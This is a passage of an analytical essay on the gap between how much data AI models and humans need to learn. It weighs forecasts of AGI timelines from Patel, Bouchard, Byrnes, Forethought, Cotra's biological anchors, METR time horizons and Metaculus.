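In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who could then work on only one project at a time, but a model can read all that code and then work on any number of projects at once. The LessWrong post on the data-efficiency gap goes further, arguing that even a permanent hundredfold gap would not prevent rapid automation of jobs.

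In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard thinks that almost every occupation changes too much for this to work, and uses AlphaStar as the example. Some top StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, who met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar couldn't learn from them. Bouchard expects such a system to do well in a match of five games but badly in one of a hundred games spread over a month.

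This describes AlphaStar well, but most office work has no opponent looking for weaknesses. A language model can also handle many changes through its prompt. If next year's tax rules fit into a document, the developer may not have to retrain the model, and the third task in the table moves from sheltered to exposed. A task stays sheltered if nobody has written the change down, or if applying it takes practice.

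### What learning on the job would add

A new employee's first months are also training, but the employer gets some work in return. A model that learned on the job, which researchers call continual learning, would pick up the city's planning procedures from the city's own cases. Nobody would have to spend $20 million in advance, so rare, local and changing work would lose most of its protection from automation.

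Copies of a model could also pool their experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel imagines billions of human-like systems that merge what they have learned. If 10,000 copies each worked in a different company, together they would gather 27 years of experience in a day. But many of those companies would refuse to let competitors benefit from what the copies learned, and nobody has shown that such different lessons can be merged reliably.

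Today's models keep notes and have long records of their earlier work in the prompt, which is how GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games. Patel considers this far from enough. In a thread that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck and blames it, rather than stodgy management, for large companies' slow adoption of language models. Mowshowitz replies that once he has worked out how to get an AI to do something, the problem stays solved. But in his account a person still has to work out how, which is worth the effort only for tasks that come up often.

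### Four conclusions from the same gap

Bouchard considers the gap an unsolved research problem that no amount of extra data or computation will overcome. The November 2025 post puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. A footnote added later that month puts the chance before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency alongside five other problems: planning in nested steps, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability.

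These numbers are hard to reconcile with Bouchard's view that nobody can predict basic research. Bouchard ends the same list of problems by saying it is impossible to tell whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away. If only one breakthrough is missing, with the same chance of arriving every year and an even chance of arriving within 120 years, the chance within seven years is about 4%. That is 40 times Bouchard's upper limit of 1 in 1,000, which would mean waiting almost 5,000 years for an even chance.

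The result changes if several breakthroughs are missing. If six separate problems each have an even chance of being solved within 30 years, the chance that researchers solve all six within seven years is about 1 in 90,000. With two such problems, it is about 1 in 45. Bouchard's confidence therefore depends on the six problems being largely independent. They probably aren't, because a system that could learn on the job from a few examples would also have solved much of continual learning and generalisation.

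Later results have also weakened two of Bouchard's supporting claims. An April 2025 post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, called ARC-AGI-2 an easy test that showed how weak the models were, but the best models have since nearly solved it. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. But in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warns that those without formal proofs may contain errors, but many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step.

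Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that language models won't become AGI and that something fundamental is missing. But he thinks the human brain proves that a far better learning algorithm exists, and that somebody could find it at any time. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he takes up an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less, using very little computation. He guesses that one consumer gaming processor would be enough, even for training. His own median date for AGI is somewhat later than 2032, so he and Bouchard disagree less about the most likely date than about how sure anyone can be.

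In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the objection that if a much better method existed, someone would already have found it. He concedes that profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, but offers wheeled suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat as exceptions. These comparisons are weak because far more people are trying to improve learning algorithms than ever tried to improve suitcases.

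Byrnes's claim that the method will need little computation requires evidence beyond the data gap. The methods in section 7 save data by using much more computation, and the brain may do the same. According to the LessWrong post, training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times what the best consumer processor can provide. Byrnes answers that his estimate comes mainly from how much computation he thinks the brain does, not from how little data it needs. The data gap is therefore evidence for a better algorithm, but hardly evidence that the algorithm would need little computation.

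According to the LessWrong post, most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and developers can close much of the rest with more computation. The missing pieces it lists include learned simulators, replay of old experience and better rewards. If the post is right, the gap is no reason to think that AGI is far away or that it will run on a home computer.

This explains Frostbite and StarCraft well. It explains less of the gap that remains when the comparison is fair, as with children's accelerating word learning or Byrnes's example of learning to drive after a virtual childhood. The author admits that nobody has built a general simulator that a language model could plan and train in. Even if researchers know roughly which parts are missing, working out how to combine them could take two years or twenty.

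Patel thinks the gap is real but that AI can create enormous value before anyone closes it. He would bet that companies will want more human software engineers in 2028 than they did in June 2026, because AI makes engineers more useful. In December 2025 he expected AGI in "the next decade or two". *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to train them on thousands of separate skills, or AGI is not imminent.

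The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that training on thousands of skills is how models become good at learning on the job. Patel uses the scaling law to show that bigger models can't cut the data needed for a given loss by much, but a reader's comment under *The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that a small drop in loss might greatly improve learning from the prompt. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 fits this idea, though it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

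### Sutskever and LeCun

Sutskever and LeCun both think that today's methods are missing something, but neither puts human-level AI very far off. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever estimated 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result. Two and a half years earlier, he had stressed reliability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes him comparing language models with his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still a long way from doing it reliably. He thought economic disappointment was unlikely, but said that if it happened, unreliability would be the most likely cause.

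Reliability depends partly on data, because each further reduction in errors takes more examples than the last. If error rates fell with data as slowly as the data term of the Chinchilla law, going from 90% to 99% correct would take about 3,700 times as much data. This estimate is only rough, since the law describes loss, not error rates, but it shows why a system can look nearly finished for years before it is reliable.

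LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. In an October 2024 talk, he said it could take years, if not a decade, to get his own approach, learning from video, to work. That is sooner than many forecasters expect, even though people often cite him as a sceptic.

### Whether automated researchers could close the gap

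According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle work that needs human-like learning by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve the problem. One of his readers called this circular, because systems that lack efficient learning would have to discover it. But a process can produce efficient learners without being one, as evolution did when it produced people despite learning extremely slowly.

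Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed case for the plan. The paper is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems in a data centre improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Its argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A data-efficient method developed on programming and mathematics might therefore also work for accountancy or nursing, even if the model that discovered it had no training in either.

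Research on data efficiency also needs little new data, because experimenters can reuse the same text. Automated researchers could try thousands of ideas in a contest as cheap to run as the Slowrun, though the results might not hold for large models.

Forethought expects data to slow the process in two ways. The first is a "paradigm tax". Models understand current methods well because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such literature exists, and a system that learns inefficiently will get little out of a few papers, so it would first have to generate a large and varied collection of examples. Second, developers now improve the quality of their data by getting it from skilled people, but once AI is better than those people, it has to produce better examples than any that exist.

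Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. But the argument depends on the slowdown factor staying constant. If it doubled with each advance, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. New methods might well move further and further from anything people have written about, which could increase the slowdown, but nobody has data on how it would change.

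The plan also has to reach its starting point, which Forethought defines as the point where a company's AI systems, working without people, would make as much progress as its human researchers would using only pre-2021 AI. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay this, because there are many examples of code but few of good judgement about which experiment to run. Bouchard's doubts apply here too, since few jobs change as constantly as research.

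Evidence from 2026 on whether AI can do research is mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

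Even a data-efficient method would need examples of each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in an occupation could wear cameras and record their screens, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Even without an intelligence explosion, those recordings might be enough for a system that still needed 100 times as much data as a person, since 300 years is 100 times as long as a three-year apprenticeship.

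Getting people to make the recordings may be harder. Companies don't want to hand over the knowledge that sets them apart, and employees may not want to train their replacements. Forethought answers that an AI developer could pay more than the knowledge earns its owner, or train a private model that only that company can use. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Private models would slow this down, because each would learn from one company's records instead of the whole industry's.

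### From biological anchors to measured trends

The best-known forecast to include data hunger explicitly is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a network that could do as much as a human brain, and then when somebody could afford it. The core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

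$$C=F\times D\times H$$

*C* is the training computation, and *D* is the number of training samples. *F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking that corresponds to one second of human thought. *H*, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds the model works before it gets feedback on a sample. Feedback might come after a second for predicting a word and after years for running a company well.

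*D*, the number of samples a model needs, represents data hunger. Cotra assumed that *D* grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. Under that assumption, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples. It also does ten times as much work on each sample, so it needs about 63 times as much computation.

The horizon length makes an even bigger difference. As an illustration, a model that uses 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹⁴ samples would take 10³⁰ operations to train if feedback arrives every second, and 10³³ if it arrives every 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). With computation quadrupling every year, that thousandfold difference delays the forecast by five years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 30 years, so her answer depended heavily on how often a model would need slow feedback.

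A mixture of tasks can keep the average horizon low. If 99.99% of the samples take a second and 0.01% take a day, the average is under ten seconds. But with 10¹⁴ samples, the day-long ones add up to 10 billion days, or 27 million years of experience. The formula includes the computation for those days but not the difficulty of obtaining them. Critics noted at the time that the report contained little about the supply of data, the problem described in premise 2 of the data-hunger argument.

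Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. A commenter on the retrospective *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* found it a little suspicious that forecasters' revisions followed the general mood, but added that the revisions came before ChatGPT. The method is vulnerable to an error in a single parameter, as the title suggests. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of about four over five years. If the true reduction is threefold a year, towards the low end of the estimates in section 1, the five-year factor is 243.

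Later forecasters mostly start from measured trends in what AI can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. (Cotra's horizon is a different measure, which concerns training.) The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has doubled faster since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

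METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. Models would get there in the second half of 2028 at the AI Futures Project's doubling pace, and in 2030 at the older pace. The starting point is uncertain because METR warns that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours.

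The trend also doesn't directly measure how much data models need. Horizons could double because models learn more efficiently or because developers bought twice as many examples, and extending the trend assumes that one or the other will continue. METR's tasks come largely from software, where data is plentiful and programs can check the results. Some forecasters therefore estimate when models will master a set of research-engineering tasks and then add time for what the tests leave out, such as larger projects and vaguer goals. Any delay from a shortage of data would belong in that added time, which is the part of the forecast that rests most on judgement.

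### Current forecasts

Forecasts of "AGI" differ by decades, partly because the definitions differ. Two of the forecasts below come from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, as listed in July 2026. The other comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

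| Forecast | What the system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a text-based Turing test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, do well on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
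| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the institute's dates apply only if it does. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% sometime after 2050.

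Its definition includes every non-physical occupation, and therefore a lot of rare, local and changing work, so a system could automate most office tasks and still not meet it. The easier Metaculus question limits how much data a system can use, since one that needs 1,000 hours to learn Montezuma's Revenge doesn't count. The harder question requires a single piece of skilled handiwork, and a developer could meet that requirement by collecting data for that task.

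The AI Futures Project uses a narrower milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. Programming is common, well-paid work whose results a program can check, so data hunger is only a small obstacle to automating it. The project then models how much faster AI research would go, which introduces the hope that automated researchers will find better ways for machines to learn.

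These forecasts are weak evidence about the data gap because few forecasters explain how much weight they give it. The institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks tend to cover skills that are easy to test, which are often the ones with the most data.

### Premises 3 and 4 after 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 Bouchard acknowledged that data efficiency had improved over the past decade, but said it was not improving nearly fast enough to close the gap within the next decade. That is premise 3. The ARC-AGI-3 results make it look wrong for learning within a prompt. Practice on similar games may explain part of the improvement, but people who have played many games also learn new ones faster.

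For skills that developers train into the parameters, we don't yet know whether the premise holds. The Slowrun's data savings come from small models, and AI companies don't publish how many examples each new model needs to learn a given skill. Rising revenue, longer time horizons and better scores in mathematics don't settle the question, because a company can achieve all of them by supplying more data.

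Premise 4 includes two routes to general competence, data for every skill or efficient learning. Over these two years, developers have got further along the first than many sceptics expected, above all in programming. But they have done so mainly where work is common or easy to check, so we can infer little from their success about the planning office in the first table.

The two routes may also be less separate than the premise suggests. Pretraining on trillions of words gave models the ability to learn from a prompt, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots in tasks it was not explicitly trained for. If each new skill makes the next one easier to learn, a developer who trains a model on common skills also makes progress on the rare ones. How much progress is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a city's planning rules, which a model can read, and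 a therapist's judgement, which nobody has written down.
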